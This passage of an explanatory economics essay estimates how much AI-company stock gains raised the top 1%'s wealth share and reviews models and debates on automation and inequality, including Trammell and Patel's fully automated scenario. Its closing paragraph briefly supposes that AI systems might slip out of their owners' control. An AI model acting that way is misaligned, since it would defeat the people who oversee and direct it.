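A crash would reduce measured inequality without making poorer households better off. In the −38% case, the bottom half lose a little money, but their share of wealth rises. They could also lose jobs. Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told Peck and Phillips that wealth gains were driving half of the growth in consumer spending, and that the economy would be unusually vulnerable to a fall in the market.

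### How much of the rise came from AI companies?

The Federal Reserve doesn't separate AI companies from others, but a rough estimate is possible. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release. The index nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and June 2026, so gains over that period make up just under half of the shares' value in June. If AI-related companies still accounted for about 75% of those gains, their gains make up about 37% of the index's value.

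Removing 37% of the value of stocks from the example above lowers the top 1%'s share to 29.8%. On these assumptions, AI-related companies account for 2.7 points of the 2.8-point increase, even though they produced only three quarters of the stock gains. This is because homes and savings, which belong mostly to other households, also grew in value over the period, and the top 1%'s share would have fallen without any stock gains.

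This is close to an upper limit. The household figures include many private companies, such as car dealerships and building firms, whose value probably didn't double. "AI-related" companies also include Microsoft and Amazon, which would have grown somewhat even without chatbots. If AI caused only half of these companies' gains, its contribution drops to about 1.3 points. Without AI, investors might also have put their money into other shares, which the same people own.

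Guha also attributes "extraordinary increases" in the stock market's value to the AI boom and the earnings expected from it. The evidence that AI has raised the wealth of the top 1% is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has lowered total employment. But the gain mainly reflects what investors expect AI companies to earn, and it would have happened even if AI had not yet replaced any workers.

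### Automation and the return on wealth

The data cover only a few years of AI, so economists use models to study its possible effects over decades. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), savers hold more capital only if they earn a higher return, so automation raises both output and the return on wealth. The simple task model instead assumes that savers will finance any number of machines at a constant return.

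Savers need the higher return because fortunes don't last. Heirs divide them, owners spend them and businesses fail, so the remaining fortunes have to grow faster if the economy is to hold more capital.

Suppose fortunes start at the same size, *W*₀, and grow at rate *g* relative to the economy. Each year a proportion *p* of them disperse, and new ones replace them. A fortune that lasts *t* years grows by a factor of e^(*gt*), and the chance that it lasts that long is e^(−*pt*). Putting these together gives:

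- Share of fortunes larger than *W* = (*W* ÷ *W*₀)^(−*p*/*g*)
- Top 1%'s share of wealth = 0.01^(1 − *g*/*p*)

The first line is a power law with exponent *p*/*g*. A lower exponent means the number of fortunes falls more slowly as their size increases, so more of the wealth is at the top.

If *p* is 4% a year, a fortune lasts 25 years on average. If *g* is 2%, a fortune takes about 35 years to double, and only a quarter of fortunes last that long, so each doubling of size leaves a quarter as many fortunes. The exponent is 2, and the top 1% own 10% of the wealth. If automation raises *g* to 3%, doubling takes 23 years and 40% of fortunes last that long. The exponent falls to 1.33, and the top 1%'s share rises to 32%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States, but they show that a small change in growth can change the top share a lot.

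Moll and colleagues applied their full model to the United States since 1980 and concluded that automation can account for part of the rise in income and wealth inequality. The model requires higher returns, but interest rates on government bonds fell for most of that period. They respond that the return on productive capital, such as business assets, matters more for large fortunes, and that these returns rose relative to economic growth. The strength of this argument depends on how well economists can measure returns on private businesses.

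This mechanism is too slow to explain much of the rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth since ChatGPT's release. If their wealth had grown one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's since the end of 2022, their share would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points. The actual increase was four times as large, which fits a jump in share prices better.

### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

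Earlier automation hit the wages of less educated workers hardest, while AI may compete more with well-paid office workers. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) used household data and a version of the task model in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They found that AI could reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality.

Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 and owns $1 million of shares, while a cleaner earns $50,000 and owns none. If AI takes over some of the lawyer's work and the lawyer's pay falls to $180,000, the lawyer earns 3.6 times as much as the cleaner instead of four times. But if AI also raises share prices by 20%, the lawyer's wealth grows by $200,000, ten times the annual loss of pay, and the cleaner's doesn't change.

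Even in the model, wages may not become more equal, because AI also complements many highly paid jobs and could make those workers more productive. Rockall and colleagues found the effect on wealth is particularly strong when firms choose how much AI to adopt. Replacing expensive workers saves more money, so firms adopt more AI where pay is high, and the savings raise capital income.

These are simulations, and the observed data match them only partly. Rising stock prices have enriched shareholders, but the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show little change in pay, and the employment gap is among workers aged 22 to 25. Few people of that age own enough stock to make up for not getting a job. According to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that the youngest families had become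 poorer over three years, while stock market gains had helped make families headed by someone aged 75 or over the wealthiest group. An average across all highly paid households would not show this difference between generations.

### If AI could do all the work

The most extreme prediction comes from the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars, taxes or other shocks intervene. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated economy.

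In the past, they argue, a country that built more factories without having more workers eventually ran short of people to staff them. Wages rose and the return on the next factory fell, which slowed the growth of large fortunes. If robots and AI can do every job, they can staff the new factories. The return on capital then no longer has to fall as capital accumulates, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

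Even if all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel's prediction that wealth will become more unequal would depend on the rich saving a larger share of their income or earning higher returns than everyone else. If every household saved the same share and earned the same return, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth wouldn't change. Today the rich do both, partly because they can invest in private companies that most people can't. With full automation, people who own nothing would also lose the wages that people usually need to start saving.

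The speed of concentration depends on how much faster the wealth of the top 1% grows than everyone else's. Suppose the top 1% start with their present 32.5% of total wealth, and their wealth grows by 8% a year while everyone else's grows by 6%. They would own 90% of the total after about 157 years. If full automation raised the two rates to 30% and 20%, it would take 37 years. In the formula from the previous model, *g* would then exceed *p*, and wealth would no longer settle into a stable distribution.

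Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital and want countries to adopt it together. A factory that needs no workers can move abroad more easily than one that depends on local staff, so a country that adopted the tax by itself might lose much of its capital.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied that people will still want things from other people even if machines can produce everything. Audiences may prefer human singers, and patients may prefer human nurses. If households always spent a fifth of their income on human work, labour's share of income could not fall below 20%. This would weaken the claim that wages disappear, but wealth could still become more concentrated, because workers might spend nearly all of their income while the owners of capital reinvested theirs.

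Another reply is that fortunes would still disperse, because rich people give money away, divide it among their children and lose it on bad investments, as most great fortunes of the past show. But these losses would have to keep pace with much faster growth. If a fortune grows by 30% a year, an heir who inherits half of it will have as much as the original fortune in less than three years. Competition could also reduce the gap in returns, for example if AI gave small savers advice as good as a billionaire's and they could invest in private companies.

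A shortage of land, energy or minerals might also limit production. Each additional robot would then eventually bring in less, and the gains would go to owners of the scarce resource. Those owners could be a different group of rich people, or ordinary homeowners if the resource were residential land.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the argument assumes present property rights will last. If most voters own nothing and no longer work, they might tax or seize the capital, and AI systems that can do every job might not remain under their owners' control. Trammell and Patel's own proposal also depends on politics, since a high enough tax on large fortunes would stop the top share from rising in their scenario.
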